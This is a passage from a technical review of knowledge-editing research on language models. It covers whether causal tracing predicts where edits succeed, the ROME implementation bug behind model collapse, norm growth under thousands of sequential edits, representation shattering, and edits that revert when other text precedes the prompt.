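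Hase and colleagues ran causal tracing on 652 CounterFact facts that GPT-J completed correctly. Many of the traces peaked in layers such as 1 to 3 or 16 to 20, outside the 4 to 9 range where editors usually intervene. The researchers used ROME to edit each fact at nine layers between the first and the 28th, the last. They compared each edit's rewrite score with the tracing effect at the same layer, using windows of five layers.

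At layer 6 the correlation was −0.13, so facts with a stronger tracing effect there were, if anything, slightly harder to edit. At most other layers it was close to zero. In regressions, the choice of layer alone explained 94.7 per cent of the variance in rewrite scores, and the tracing effect alone explained 1.6 per cent. Together they explained 94.8 per cent, so the tracing effect adds almost no information about the rewrite score once the edited layer is known.

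Hase and colleagues repeated the analysis on the 74 facts whose traces were concentrated in a few layers, in case most facts are spread over so many layers that any edit would affect part of them. Adding the trace raised the explained variance only from 92.7 to 92.9 per cent. They reached the same conclusion with GPT-2 XL, with the zsRE dataset, with windows of ten layers, and with a localisation method that sets MLP outputs to zero instead of restoring them.

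### Whether near-perfect scores hide a relation

ROME's average rewrite score was 99 per cent at layer 6 and above 96 per cent at every tested layer except the last. When almost every edit succeeds, the scores vary so little that a real relation between tracing results and editing success could go unnoticed.

The 94.7 per cent for the choice of layer is also less informative than it sounds. ROME's new value needs attention in a later layer to carry it to the end of the prompt. Layer 28 is the last layer, so an edit there cannot affect the answer. The error figures that Hase and colleagues publish imply that the scores had a standard deviation of about 0.32, roughly what we would expect if edits failed almost completely at one of the nine layers and succeeded at the rest. Most of the variance that the choice of layer explains therefore probably comes from the difference between the last layer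 and the others.

A fairer test needs scores that vary more. Hase and colleagues ran the same regressions for other measures and other editors, with these results (variance explained, in per cent):

| Editor and score | Layer alone | Layer and tracing |
|---|---|---|
| ROME, rewrite score | 94.7 | 94.8 |
| ROME, paraphrases | 27.9 | 30.3 |
| ROME, average of rewrite, paraphrase and locality scores | 62.0 | 62.9 |
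| MEMIT, rewrite score | 67.7 | 67.8 |
| Capped fine-tuning of one layer, rewrite score | 75.6 | 75.8 |
| Capped fine-tuning of five layers, rewrite score | 77.5 | 77.7 |

On paraphrases, the choice of layer leaves 72 per cent of the variance unexplained, and tracing accounts for only 2.4 points of that. Tracing adds only 0.2 points with fine-tuning, which also avoids the problem with the last layer because the changed matrix acts on the vector at the end of the prompt too. So ROME's near-perfect scores do not mask a strong relation between tracing and editing success.

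The strength of a causal trace may be weakly related to editing success, because the gain in explained variance on paraphrases is too large to be chance. But explained variance does not show the direction of an effect. When Hase and colleagues plotted the average of the three editing scores against the strength of the trace, the relation was slightly negative at most layers, so a strong trace at a layer would be a poor reason to edit there.

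### Making the edit resemble the trace

Causal tracing starts from a noisy subject and recovers the true answer, while editing starts from a clean subject and inserts a false one. To test whether this difference explained the lack of a relation between tracing results and editing success, Hase and colleagues designed four variants of the editing problem. Their example is the prompt "Autonomous University of Madrid, which is located in", where the true answer is Spain.

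| Editing problem | Subject | What the edit does |
|---|---|---|
| Error Injection (the standard problem) | Clean | Makes "Sweden" more probable |
| Tracing Reversal | Clean | Makes the model's output for the noisy subject more probable |
| Fact Erasure | Clean | Makes "Spain" less probable |
| Fact Amplification | Clean | Makes "Spain" more probable |
| Fact Forcing | Noisy | Makes "Spain" more probable |

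The experiments covered all five problems with ROME, MEMIT and the two forms of capped fine-tuning. Including the tracing results raised the explained variance in rewrite scores by at most 3.2 percentage points. For Fact Erasure the gain was at most 0.3 points, which is perhaps the most surprising result, because one would expect a fact's location to matter most for deleting it.

The largest gains came from Fact Forcing with fine-tuning, where the trace raised the explained variance from 63.4 to 66.6 per cent for five layers and from 69.7 to 72.4 per cent for one. Fact Amplification has the same target and aim but uses a clean subject, and its gains were about a third as large. Hase and colleagues therefore attribute the relation to the noisy subject. A trace best predicts an edit's success when the edit copies the conditions of the trace. With ROME, however, the trace added only 0.3 points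 to the explained variance for Fact Forcing, and there is no practical need for a model to answer correctly about a garbled subject. Always editing an early-to-middle layer still worked better than choosing the layer from each fact's trace.

### Why edits succeed away from the traced layers

ROME can change a fact by editing a layer where causal tracing gives little evidence that the fact is stored. Hase and colleagues suggest that this works because an edit to one layer can override what five or ten other layers add to the residual stream, whether they come before or after it. They summarise the hypothesis as "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do."

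They did not test this, and they see a difficulty with it. Later layers depend on receiving the right input from earlier ones, so it should matter where information enters the stream. They cite a 2021 study of the language model BERT by Zhao and colleagues as evidence that layers cannot be rearranged at will without badly damaging a model. When Meng and colleagues proposed that any middle layer could store any fact, they had cited the same study as evidence that layers can change places with little effect. Both interpretations could be right if swapping neighbouring layers does little harm and larger rearrangements do a lot.

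ROME may have worked at both layer 1 and layer 25 of GPT-J because of how it finds the value it writes. The two layers are too far apart for the result to be explained by neighbouring layers being interchangeable. ROME uses gradient descent to find a vector that makes the model produce the new answer, and this search does not require the chosen layer to have helped recall the old one. It should succeed at any layer with enough layers after it to carry the vector to the end of the prompt and turn it into a word.

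These results are consistent with the conjecture by Meng and colleagues. If any middle layer can hold any fact, we should not expect a trace to identify the best one to edit. But the results do show that choosing the edit layer from a trace doesn't work.

Hase and colleagues argue that tracing and editing answer different questions. Researchers use tracing to find which vectors carry a fact while the model computes an answer, and editing to find where changing the weights works best. Hase and colleagues grant that tracing was useful in drawing attention to the subject's last token, since ROME works better on average when it writes there than at other tokens. Later editing experiments showed that MLP weights are better targets than attention weights, although both can have large tracing effects. Hase and colleagues note that even the evidence on tokens rests on averages, and that a fact-by-fact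 comparison would be stronger. Their results come from short English prompts and two models with at most 6 billion weights. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (2025) addresses a separate problem and doubts that a successful edit is evidence of where a fact was stored.

### How researchers choose the layer now

The EasyEdit toolkit has a default layer for editing GPT-2 XL, so its users can skip causal tracing. Benz, Stöpler and colleagues (2026), in *KNOWLEDGEDEBUGGER*, edited the default, layer 17, to change Elon Musk's birthplace to Germany. The edit succeeded, although causal tracing pointed to layer 7. Editing layer 7 gave similar results.

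Benz and colleagues also found that the traced layer changed with the wording of the prompt. For three sentences placing the Eiffel Tower in Paris, the trace led to layers 16, 12 and 20. For the Space Needle, it moved from layer 18 to layer 14. These are a few examples chosen by hand, and the researchers call for a proper study. But since the fact stays the same when the wording changes, a trace can at best indicate a region of the model if the pattern holds.

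Some researchers still begin with a trace and then check it by editing. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) repeats Meng and colleagues' tracing experiments on Gemma-2-2B, a Google model. It edits layers 3 to 10, where the effects of severing the MLP layers and severing attention differed most. It also compares eight candidate layer ranges by applying MEMIT to the same 1,000 CounterFact records in each.

*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) shows why such a check is needed. It studies models that fill in masked tokens instead of writing from left to right. In one of them, LLaDA, tracing effects and editing success had a correlation of 0.98 across layers. In another, Dream, the correlation was only 0.33, because edits kept working well in layers where the tracing effect had already declined. Two other localisation methods closely agreed with tracing in both models, so neither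 would have predicted Dream's broad range of good layers. The researchers chose their edit site by measuring edits directly. The 0.98 correlation does not contradict Hase and colleagues, because it compares layers with each other, and Meng and colleagues had also found agreement at that level. It does not show that the trace of a single fact predicts how well that fact can be edited.

A more thorough search suggests that tracing each fact is unnecessary anyway. Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026), in *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them*, edited facts at every layer of GPT-2 XL, LLaMA2-7B and Gemma3-12B, using a stabilised version of ROME. They compared the best layer for each fact with the single layer that did best on the whole dataset, which they call the golden layer. On CounterFact, the golden layer reached a rewrite accuracy of between 98.7 and 100 per cent in the three models, which left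 almost nothing to gain from choosing a layer for each fact. The gap was larger on WikiBio, another editing dataset (rewrite accuracy in per cent):

| Layer chosen by | GPT-2 XL | Gemma3-12B |
|---|---|---|
| Trying every layer for each fact | 89.0 | 93.0 |
| One golden layer for all facts | 82.6 | 85.4 |
| Causal tracing | 68.9 | 68.2 |

The first row is a demanding standard because it shows the best of dozens of attempts at each fact. Even so, editing one fixed layer came much closer to it than editing the layer chosen by tracing.

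A golden layer found on one dataset generally worked on others, so researchers can look for it using facts they do not intend to edit. Datta and colleagues propose estimating it without trial edits, using gradients, which measure how strongly small changes in each layer would affect the old and the new answer. They report that this works better than causal tracing. They also take golden layers as a sign that the knowledge relevant to editing is unevenly distributed over the model, but the scores alone do not show this, since a layer may be good to edit because of what later layers do with its output.

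The best layer to edit also depends on the measure. When Hase and colleagues measured how much an edit disturbed the model's general description of the subject, later layers usually did better than early ones, contrary to the trend for most other scores.

Tracing still brings some benefit in some settings. *Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) tests three ways of choosing layers in Gemma3, for an editor that uses learned networks to compute the weight change. Editing layers chosen by tracing, rather than the last three layers, raised a fine-grained measure of generalisation from 70.9 to 75.0 per cent but lowered fine-grained locality from 19.8 to 17.4 per cent. Choosing layers separately for each input raised generalisation to 76.3 per cent and kept locality at 19.7 per cent. All three methods scored between 94.8 and 96.0 per cent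 on the basic test of whether the edit worked.

### Models outside the GPT family

The early tracing experiments used GPT-style models, and the pattern varied somewhat among them. Meng and colleagues noticed that attention in the first layers mattered more in GPT-J and the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX than in GPT-2 XL.

*Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (Choe, Cho and colleagues, 2025) traced 17 models from several families, using 100 facts that the model answered correctly. In the GPT and LLaMA models, restoring early MLP layers at the subject's last token had the largest effects, as in the original work. In Alibaba's Qwen models, early attention layers had larger effects than MLP layers. A DeepSeek model showed the same pattern, but it is a distilled version of Qwen, so it hardly counts as a separate family.

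The two parts of the tracing procedure gave conflicting results for these models. Restoring early attention in Qwen recovered much of the answer, yet severing the same layers barely reduced the effect. Either restoration exaggerates the role of attention or severing fails to block it. Choe and colleagues chose the second explanation after a third experiment, in which they set the output of attention or of the MLP to zero over five consecutive layers and counted how many of the model's 50 top-ranked tokens were related to the subject. In Qwen, removing early attention reduced that count more than removing the MLP layers did. All three experiments measure recall, and none involves editing a weight. Given the results for GPT-J, it would be premature to conclude that one should edit attention in Qwen.

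Mixture-of-experts models raise a more basic problem for methods like ROME. In the two that Bandarkar and colleagues studied, GLM-4.5-Air and Qwen3-30B-A3B, a router chooses eight of a layer's 128 experts for each token. Every expert has its own matrix, and a rephrased question may go to different experts, so choosing a layer doesn't determine which matrix to change.

When the researchers compared right and wrong answers across languages, they left out experts that were active for many questions. Switching off the experts they identified for a question made 48.0 per cent of GLM's correct answers wrong, and 35.5 per cent of Qwen's. Switching off experts identified for a different question made only about 7 per cent wrong, and switching off random experts about 5 per cent. The selected experts were therefore largely specific to their question.

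The selected experts were spread fairly evenly over the layers in Qwen and were only slightly more common in the later middle layers in GLM. Switching experts off also turned a few wrong answers into right ones, which Bandarkar and colleagues take as a sign that the model can retrieve the same fact by another route. The method worked noticeably less well on facts that the model got right in more than 80 per cent of the languages, perhaps because such facts have more backup routes, and it cannot be applied to a fact that the model gets right in every language. When the researchers instead made the router favour the selected experts, the model's answers did not improve. They conclude that these experts are necessary but not sufficient for retrieving a fact, and they leave open whether the experts store the fact or only carry out one step in recalling it.

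## Models that break down after one edit or after thousands

A single ROME edit, even when made at a layer where edits normally work, can leave a language model unable to write a coherent sentence. Researchers traced this failure to a difference between ROME's published formula and its code. Models also break down gradually over hundreds or thousands of edits, and the explanations for that are less complete.

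### Finding the collapse

Yang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing*, used ROME to edit GPT-J once for every record in CounterFact, starting each time from the unedited model. Running full benchmarks after every edit would have taken too long, so they measured perplexity on 50 sentences of ordinary text. Some edits raised perplexity enormously. The 30 models with the highest perplexity all did much worse on three standard tasks. After one edit, which inserted the claim that Elon Musk had acquired Twitter, GPT-J wrote meaningless text and scored close to random guessing on the tasks.

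GPT-2 XL and Llama2-7B also collapsed after some CounterFact edits. zsRE edits caused no such failures in GPT-J, so anyone who tested ROME only on zsRE would have missed the problem.

Locality scores could also miss a breakdown. When Yang and colleagues edited GPT-2 XL to change the maker of the product Motion from Apple to Microsoft, the edit received a perfect locality score. But perplexity rose from about 69 to 6,275, and accuracy on PIQA, a test with two options per question, was 54.6 per cent. Another edit, which changed Vanderbilt University's location from Nashville to Toronto, scored zero for locality, although perplexity stayed at 68 and PIQA accuracy was 70.8 per cent.

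In *Rebuilding ROME*, Gupta, Baskaran and Anumanchipalli (2024) studied the same failures, which they call disabling edits. Their group had found them while editing one model many times in a row. A disabling edit ruined the model wherever it came in the sequence, and its update matrix was unusually large. The researchers then looked for the cause of these large updates.

### One formula and two keys

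ROME's formula uses the key k several times, and the derivation requires the same key each time, namely the one averaged over short random openings. Gupta and colleagues first searched the derivation for a reason why some updates should be so large and found none. They then read the code and found that it combined the averaged key with a second key, taken from the bare prompt with nothing in front of it. If a is the averaged key and b the bare one, the code computes

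W′ = W + (v − Wb)(C⁻¹a)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹a)ᵀb)

Yang, Sun and colleagues, who also wrote *The Butterfly Effect*, found the same discrepancy independently in *Understanding the Collapse of LLMs in Model Editing* (2024), later published as *The Fall of ROME*. They compared the numerator and denominator of the update in normal and collapse cases. The updates in collapse cases were huge because the denominator was close to zero. In GPT-2 XL, the denominator fell from 9.60 to 0.04, while the average size of the numerator roughly doubled, from 80 to 169. In GPT-J, the denominator fell from 12.78 to 0.04.

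### The denominator in two dimensions

The two-dimensional example used earlier for ROME shows how this happens. C and W are the identity matrix, the averaged key is a = (1, 0) and the desired value is v = (0, 2). If the bare key is b = (0.8, 0.6), the denominator is 0.8 and the code produces [0 0; 1.75 1], which is close to the correct [0 0; 2 1].

Now let the bare key be b = (0.01, 1), which is almost at right angles to a, so the denominator drops to 0.01. The gap v − Wb is (−0.01, 1), and dividing it by 0.01 gives (−1, 100), so the new matrix is [0 0; 100 1]. The table compares this result with the results of using either key throughout.

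| Key | Output before the edit | Averaged key throughout | Bare key throughout | Both keys, as in the code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged, (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (0, 2) | (1, 0.01) | (0, 100) |
| Bare, (0.01, 1) | (0.01, 1) | (0, 1.02) | (0, 2) | (0, 2) |
| Another subject, (0.8, 0.6) | (0.8, 0.6) | (0, 2.2) | (0.79, 1.21) | (0, 80.6) |

When the edit uses both keys, it still maps the bare key exactly to the desired value, because the small denominator cancels for that key. But every other key that overlaps with a gets an enormous output. In a real model, where C is not the identity, the denominator is small when b is almost at right angles to C⁻¹a.

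### Why only some subjects cause it

The code mixes the two keys in every edit, but they are usually similar. Yang and colleagues found that in nearly all the collapse cases in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, the subject was a single token at the start of the prompt. The bare key then comes from the first token of the input, while the averaged key comes from the same word at later positions.

These models represent first tokens very differently from later ones. At the edited layer of GPT-2 XL, the keys of first tokens averaged 0.58 from their common centre, compared with 13.9 for later tokens. This difference existed before any edit and also appeared in normal prompts. When the researchers put random text in front of the prompts from the collapse cases, the keys for those prompts looked normal.

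The cause of this difference is only partly clear. One reason may be that the first token has no earlier tokens to attend to. In the encoder of T5-3B, where attention runs in both directions, first tokens look like the rest. The position embedding, which encodes a token's place in the text, may also contribute. Giving the first token the second token's position embedding lowered average perplexity in the GPT-2 XL collapse cases from about 19,900 to 1,400, but did not prevent collapse in GPT-J.

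The tokenizers of Llama2-7B, Llama3-8B and Mistral-7B place a special marker before every input, so the subject never comes first. This is why these models survive the edits that ruin GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. When Yang and colleagues removed the marker, the three models collapsed too. Llama2-7B also collapses after 21 other CounterFact edits whose subjects end in a full stop, and nobody has explained why the full stop matters.

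### What the repair fixes

Both groups repaired ROME by using the averaged key throughout. Yang and colleagues report the highest perplexity that any edit produced:

| Model and edits | GPT-2 XL | GPT-J | Llama2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 68.8 | 49.0 | 33.2 |
| Original code, collapse cases | 26,084.7 | 25,909.2 | 10,574.8 |
| Repaired code, collapse cases | 70.7 | 51.8 | 33.2 |
| Original code, normal cases | 74.3 | 50.8 | 36.7 |
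| Repaired code, normal cases | 70.3 | 50.6 | 33.6 |

The repaired code leaves the model intact, but in the collapse cases it mostly fails to insert the fact. Efficacy in those cases was 5.2 per cent in GPT-2 XL and 30.6 per cent in GPT-J, compared with more than 90 per cent normally. It fails because a prompt that starts with the subject hardly triggers the edit. In the two-dimensional example, using the averaged key throughout moves the output for the bare key only from (0.01, 1) to (0, 1.02).

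Yang and colleagues therefore add random text before such prompts when they use the edited model. This raised efficacy to 100 per cent in both GPT models, but generalisation was still only 16.9 per cent in GPT-2 XL and 32.9 per cent in GPT-J. Adding random text is a workaround, since people who ask about China don't usually begin with a random sentence.

Gupta and colleagues also tried using the bare key throughout. In the two-dimensional example, this edit works for the bare prompt, but its effect almost disappears when other text precedes the subject. In GPT-2 XL, success on paraphrases was 88.7 per cent with the bare key and 95.8 per cent with the averaged key.

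The error would have been hard to detect from average benchmark scores. Across 5,000 separate edits to GPT-J, the repair raised the combined score from 89.3 to 92.2. For GPT-2 XL, the score fell slightly, from 89.4 to 89.2. The gain was much larger when Gupta and colleagues made the same 5,000 edits to GPT-J one after another, because the edits then accumulated in the same model. The repair raised that score from 57.5 to 80.2.

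Benz and colleagues tested the explanation on three GPT-2 XL edits that earlier studies had not used. The first placed Sri Lanka south of Australia, using a prompt that began with a subject of several tokens. The second made Paris the capital of Germany, using a prompt with a one-token subject in the middle. Neither harmed the model. The third placed China in Antarctica, using a prompt that began with a one-token subject. Perplexity rose fiftyfold, and the denominator and the size of the update were off by three orders of magnitude. The repaired version of ROME brought all these measures back to normal.

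The explanation correctly predicted which of the three edits would fail, so the repair is not ad hoc, though three edits are a small sample. The failure came from a mistake in how the code carried out the algebra, which the model's unusual representation of first tokens exposed. Neither the mistake nor that representation is related to where the model stores facts, and the repair would make just as much sense if the edited matrix had never contained the old fact.

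### When the edited matrix grows

The repaired version of ROME still degrades a model over many edits. After 5,000 successive edits to GPT-J, Gupta and colleagues measured a locality of 59.5 per cent, compared with 80.6 per cent when each edit started from a fresh model. The updates also grew steadily larger. Gupta and colleagues regard the remaining decline as an inherent limitation of ROME.

Gupta, Prateepamornkul and colleagues (2025), in *Lifelong Sequential Knowledge Editing without Model Degradation*, studied this slower decline over 10,000 edits, made in batches of 100. They tracked the Frobenius norm of each edited matrix, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. MEMIT and AlphaEdit both change layers 4 to 8 of Llama3-8B. The norm rose to more than ten times its original value with MEMIT and to about twice with AlphaEdit.

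A matrix with larger weights generally produces larger outputs, which are added to the residual stream along with the outputs of every other layer. Each later layer rescales the sum to a standard size before processing it. If a few layers add much larger outputs, the rescaling shrinks the contributions of all the others.

Suppose each of a model's 32 MLP layers adds a vector of length 1, all at right angles, and ignore attention. Five layers account for 16 per cent of the squared length of the sum. If their outputs double, their share rises to 43 per cent, and if they grow tenfold, to 95 per cent. A real model will not match these figures exactly, because edits do not enlarge the output equally for every key, but a change in five layers can outweigh the other 27.

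Gupta and colleagues call this effect "importance hacking". They argue that it lets the edited layers override information from elsewhere in the model, which helps edits succeed but also damages general abilities. Hase and colleagues had suggested a similar override to explain why ROME works at layers with weak causal traces.

The search for the value vector may contribute to the problem by making the new answer too probable. Before editing, facts that the models recalled correctly had an average probability of 0.39 in GPT-2 XL and 0.49 in Llama3-8B. After editing with EMMET, the version of ROME that handles batches, edited facts reached 0.98 and 0.99. Gupta and colleagues therefore stop the search as soon as the new answer is the most probable token in every context used in the search. After 10,000 edits to Llama3-8B, this raised AlphaEdit's combined score from 61.9 to 72.8 and MEMIT's from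 50.1 to 57.2.

They take the improvement to confirm that this overfitting is one cause of the decline. Stopping early delayed the loss of general abilities with MEMIT and AlphaEdit. But with EMMET it made no clear difference to those abilities, even though the probability of edited facts in Llama3-8B fell from 0.99 to 0.61. Stopping early may also keep the value vectors shorter, so the benefit could come from smaller weight changes rather than less overfitting.

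Their full method, ENCORE, also limits the norm in the objective that determines the weight change. They report 10,000 edits without loss of performance on general tasks. The researchers first proposed two causes, overfitting and norm growth, and each part of ENCORE addresses one of them, although the evidence for norm growth is stronger. Norm growth does damage because transformer layers add their outputs together, and they would do so wherever a model stored its facts.

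### AlphaEdit's projection

MEMIT makes changes to the outputs for old keys costly, whereas AlphaEdit tries to rule them out. Let K₀ again contain a sample of old keys. The matrix

P = I − K₀(K₀ᵀK₀)⁻¹K₀ᵀ

removes from any vector the part that lies in the directions of those keys. This form requires that no old key is a combination of the others. What remains is at right angles to all of them and lies in what mathematicians call the null space of K₀ᵀ. In particular, PK₀ = 0.

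For a new key k and the gap r = v − Wk between the desired and the current output, Liu and colleagues give AlphaEdit's update as

Δ = r kᵀP (K_pK_pᵀP + kkᵀP + μI)⁻¹

Here K_p contains the keys of all earlier edits, and μ is a positive number that keeps the inverse stable. P makes ΔK₀ zero for any new fact. The term with K_p reduces changes to earlier edits.

In the two-dimensional example, suppose AlphaEdit should protect the key (0.8, 0.6) while sending (1, 0) to (0, 2). With no earlier edits and μ close to zero, the new matrix is roughly

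W′ = [0 1.33; 2 −1.67]

The projected edit inserts the new fact and leaves the output for (0.8, 0.6) unchanged. But it moves the output for the unprotected key (0, 1) to (1.33, −1.67), further from its original value than either ROME edit did in the original example. The weight change is also larger, with a norm of 3.7 compared with 2.2 without the projection. Protecting one key completely can therefore change the outputs for other keys more.

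GPT-2 XL's keys have 6,400 entries, so a sample of 100,000 keys would normally leave no direction entirely unused. An editing method therefore has to treat directions that the sample hardly uses as if they were free, which makes the protection approximate.

AlphaEdit's constraint is based on a cause of damage, because changing the outputs for old keys does disturb old facts. But that cause concerns the algebra of the update, which does not determine how the model will answer, for example, a negated version of the edited fact.

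### How fast repeated edits can add up

AlphaEdit's record of earlier edits may do more than its projection to keep a model working through many edits. Liu and colleagues compared versions of MEMIT, EMMET and AlphaEdit with and without this record over 10,000 edits, made one at a time. All three lasted for thousands of edits with the record but typically broke down after a few hundred without it, even though AlphaEdit still had its projection.

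To explain the difference, they calculated how large the edited matrix can become after t edits. They also analysed a third type of editor, which they call batch-equivalent. It keeps running totals of all the keys and gaps so far, and after each edit the weights are the same as if it had made all the edits at once to the original model.

The table gives the upper limits. C_k and C_r are the greatest lengths of the keys and gaps, λ is the smallest eigenvalue of K₀K₀ᵀ, and α measures how much the keys use their least-used direction. The last column gives an example with a single weight, where the old key, every new key and every gap equal 1.

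| Editor | Greatest possible growth of the norm | Growth in the example after 10,000 edits |
|---|---|---|
| Without a record of earlier edits | t · C_r / (2√λ) | 5,000 |
| With a record of earlier edits | (C_r · C_k / α) · (1 + log t) | About 8.8 |
| Batch-equivalent | C_r · C_k / α | About 1 |

In the example, an editor without a record adds 1/2 to the weight with every edit. With a record, each edit must leave more earlier keys undisturbed, so the first edit adds 1/2, the second 1/3 and the third 1/4. The total then grows logarithmically. After t edits, the batch-equivalent weight is t/(t + 1) above its starting value.

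These are worst cases, and the comparison somewhat favours the batch-equivalent editor. Its gaps are relative to the original weights, so a constant gap means a fixed target. The other two editors' gaps are relative to the current weights, so a constant gap means the target moves further away with each edit.

In the experiments, the norms grew in the order expected from the limits. With MEMIT and a record of earlier edits, the norm rose steeply at around 6,000 edits, just as editing performance and accuracy on a sentiment test fell sharply. The batch-equivalent version of MEMIT still inserted 91.3 per cent of facts after 10,000 edits to Qwen3-8B, compared with 98.8 per cent after 1,000. Accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell only from 72.5 to 70.5 per cent. The norm of layer 4 was still growing slowly, rising from 170 to 212 over the same period.

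In these results, locality on CounterFact was 11.3 per cent after 1,000 edits and 8.8 per cent after 10,000. The scores are low partly because Liu and colleagues use a strict measure, which requires the original answer to be the model's first choice. Even SERAC, which does not change the model's weights, scored only 21.6 per cent on Llama3-8B. The fall from 11.3 to 8.8 per cent is still a real loss.

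The analysis also helps explain why trimming updates, as RECT and PRUNE do, has had limited success. Making each change smaller does not necessarily affect whether the total change grows linearly or logarithmically. When Liu and colleagues applied such methods to AlphaEdit without its record of earlier edits, the methods delayed the model's breakdown by only a few hundred edits.

The theory is weakest when a model is close to collapse, because it assumes fixed limits on the lengths of keys and gaps. Liu and colleagues note that both can grow with the weights as collapse approaches. Larger gaps then produce larger updates, which enlarge the weights again. *Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last* (2026) also identifies a feedback loop in the norm. It ties the length of each value vector to a reference length from the original model, and reports that this makes edited models last much longer. The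 fixed reference may work poorly when the difficulty of the edits changes a lot.

The theory also assumes that the keys use every direction to some extent, whereas AlphaEdit relies on directions that the old keys do not use. The equivalence with a single batch fails when MEMIT spreads an edit over several layers, because the edited layers affect one another's keys and gaps. In that setting, Liu and colleagues got better results by recomputing the desired value on the current model for each edit. After 10,000 zsRE edits, 98.3 per cent succeeded, compared with 91.3 per cent when they made all the edits in one batch. The batch solution is optimal for MEMIT's objective but evidently does not produce the best answers from the model.

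Rounding errors can accumulate even where the equivalence holds in theory. After 10,000 edits on CounterFact, one implementation that updated its matrices step by step had a success rate of 81.2 per cent, while another that recomputed the weights from the original model matched the batch editor at 91.3 per cent.

The batch-equivalent editor is not ad hoc, because it follows from an account of how updates accumulate that also fits the limited effect of trimming. It still treats the matrix as a set of key-value pairs to preserve, without a test of whether the model stores its facts there.

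### When an edit distorts related facts

Nishi, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *Representation Shattering in Transformers*, suggest that the damage comes from how a model represents related entities. They propose that the model arranges these entities in a geometric pattern, such as a ring for the months of the year, and that editing one fact distorts the whole pattern. They call this distortion representation shattering.

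The researchers invented a world of 2,048 entities so that they would know exactly which facts belonged together. The entities form three separate rings, each in a different random order. In each ring, eight relations connect every entity to its neighbours one to four steps away in both directions, making 24 relations in all. A typical fact is that entity 8 comes two steps clockwise from entity 6 in the first ring. The researchers trained a small two-layer transformer on random walks through this network, alternating entities and relations.

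The model recalled 93.7 to 99.4 per cent of the facts, depending on the ring. It did almost as well on facts that were absent from its training data but could be inferred by reversing a relation it had learned. When the researchers projected its internal vectors onto a plane, the entities formed a ring in the right order.

They then edited the model and measured how far the pattern had changed. Let D₀ contain the distances between the vectors of every pair of entities before the edit, and D₁ the distances afterwards. The measure is

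R = ‖D₁ − D₀‖ / ‖D₀‖

where the double bars stand for the Frobenius norm. R is zero if every distance stays the same.

Even edits that corrected a mistake in the model lowered its recall by about 22 percentage points on average. Among these edits, R accounted for about 90 per cent of the variation in the loss of accuracy (r² = 0.905). The researchers also replaced correct answers with entities one to four steps away. The table shows what a single ROME edit did to relations it was supposed to preserve.

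| Steps from the old answer to the new one | Average change in recall (percentage points) | Average R |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.9 | 1.80 |
| 2 | −66.7 | 20.84 |
| 3 | −75.5 | 25.32 |
| 4 | −75.4 | 27.28 |

Other editors, including MEMIT, PMET and AlphaEdit, also distorted the pattern more when the new answer was further away. Most of the damage appears between one step and two, although even four steps is a short distance on a ring of 2,048 entities.

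Nishi and colleagues found a similar pattern in Llama 3 8B Instruct. They used MEMIT to insert wrong answers to prompts such as "January is followed eight months later by the month of", where the right answer is September. In separate runs of 36 edits each, the new answers were one, two or three months too early. The further off the answers were, the more the model's ring of months broke up and the worse the model did on a reasoning benchmark.

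The researchers call this compelling evidence that shattering causes the damage, but do not claim proof. A simpler explanation also fits the evidence. A new answer further from the old one may need a larger weight change, and a large enough change would harm the model whether or not it stored facts in rings.

The size of R also suggests that much of the effect may come from vectors becoming far too long, which also happens when the norm of an edited matrix grows too large. If an edit only rearranged the entities among their existing places, R could not exceed about 1.4. If the published values are plain ratios, as the formula implies, an R above 20 means that the distances had grown roughly twentyfold.

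To separate the two explanations, researchers could compare edits that change the weights by the same amount but move the answer by different distances. If the edits that moved the answer farther still did more damage, the model's arrangement of related facts would be part of the cause. Nishi and colleagues offer no fix, but they suggest that researchers may have to rethink locate-then-edit methods altogether, and they mention retrieval and further training on synthetic documents as alternatives.

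## Whether an edit overwrites the old fact or suppresses it

An edited model can give the new answer to a plain question but return to the old one when other text comes before the question. The new answer could come from either of two changes inside the model. The edit may overwrite the old fact, removing the information needed to produce the old answer, or suppress it, leaving that information in place but outweighed by the new answer. The usual tests don't distinguish between these changes, because efficacy and generalisation measure only which answer the model gives, and locality measures its answers about other facts.

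### Prompts that bring back the old answer

*Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing* calls an edit superficial if the model gives the new answer to the plain prompt but the old one when certain text precedes that prompt. The researchers tried three kinds of text: a short Wikipedia summary about the old answer, the old answer repeated several times, and a question linking the subject to the old answer. In their example, an edit changes the US president from Joe Biden to Donald Trump, but the model names Biden again if the prompt first asks whether Biden is the president.

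The table shows how often, in per cent, LLaMA3-8B-Instruct returned to the old answer on facts from CounterFact. All six editors had an efficacy of at least 94.9 per cent.

| Editor | Wikipedia summary | Repetition | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 49.5 | 30.7 | 29.1 |
| MEND | 35.2 | 34.5 | 33.7 |
| ROME | 55.0 | 61.7 | 38.4 |
| MEMIT | 52.8 | 40.2 | 37.2 |
| PMET | 70.3 | 66.7 | 39.3 |
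| AlphaEdit | 72.5 | 68.2 | 34.5 |

To build the test set, the researchers edited facts with ROME, MEMIT and MEND and kept only the prompts that made at least one of the edited models revert, so these rates don't describe edits in general. They did not use PMET or AlphaEdit to select the prompts, but the model reverted more often with those editors than with ROME after the first two kinds of opening. The weakness is therefore not limited to the three editors used to select the prompts.

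A bigger difficulty is that all three openings contain the old answer. Language models often copy words from the prompt, so a model with no trace of the old fact might still answer "Biden" when the prompt repeats the name. Repeating a third name instead, such as Barack Obama, would test this. If the model then answered "Obama", copying would explain much of the reversion.

### Where the reversion arises

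To find the cause, the researchers ran each prompt with and without the opening text, then copied single vectors from the run with the text into the run without it. Copying the vector at the subject's last token in an early layer made the new answer less probable. Copying the vector at the end of the prompt in a late layer made the old answer more probable than the new one.

They identify two causes. In LLaMA3's earlier layers (5 to 15, for example), the opening text makes it harder for the new answer to build up at the subject, although the old answer does not build up there either. In later layers, some attention heads add the old answer to the vector at the end of the prompt.

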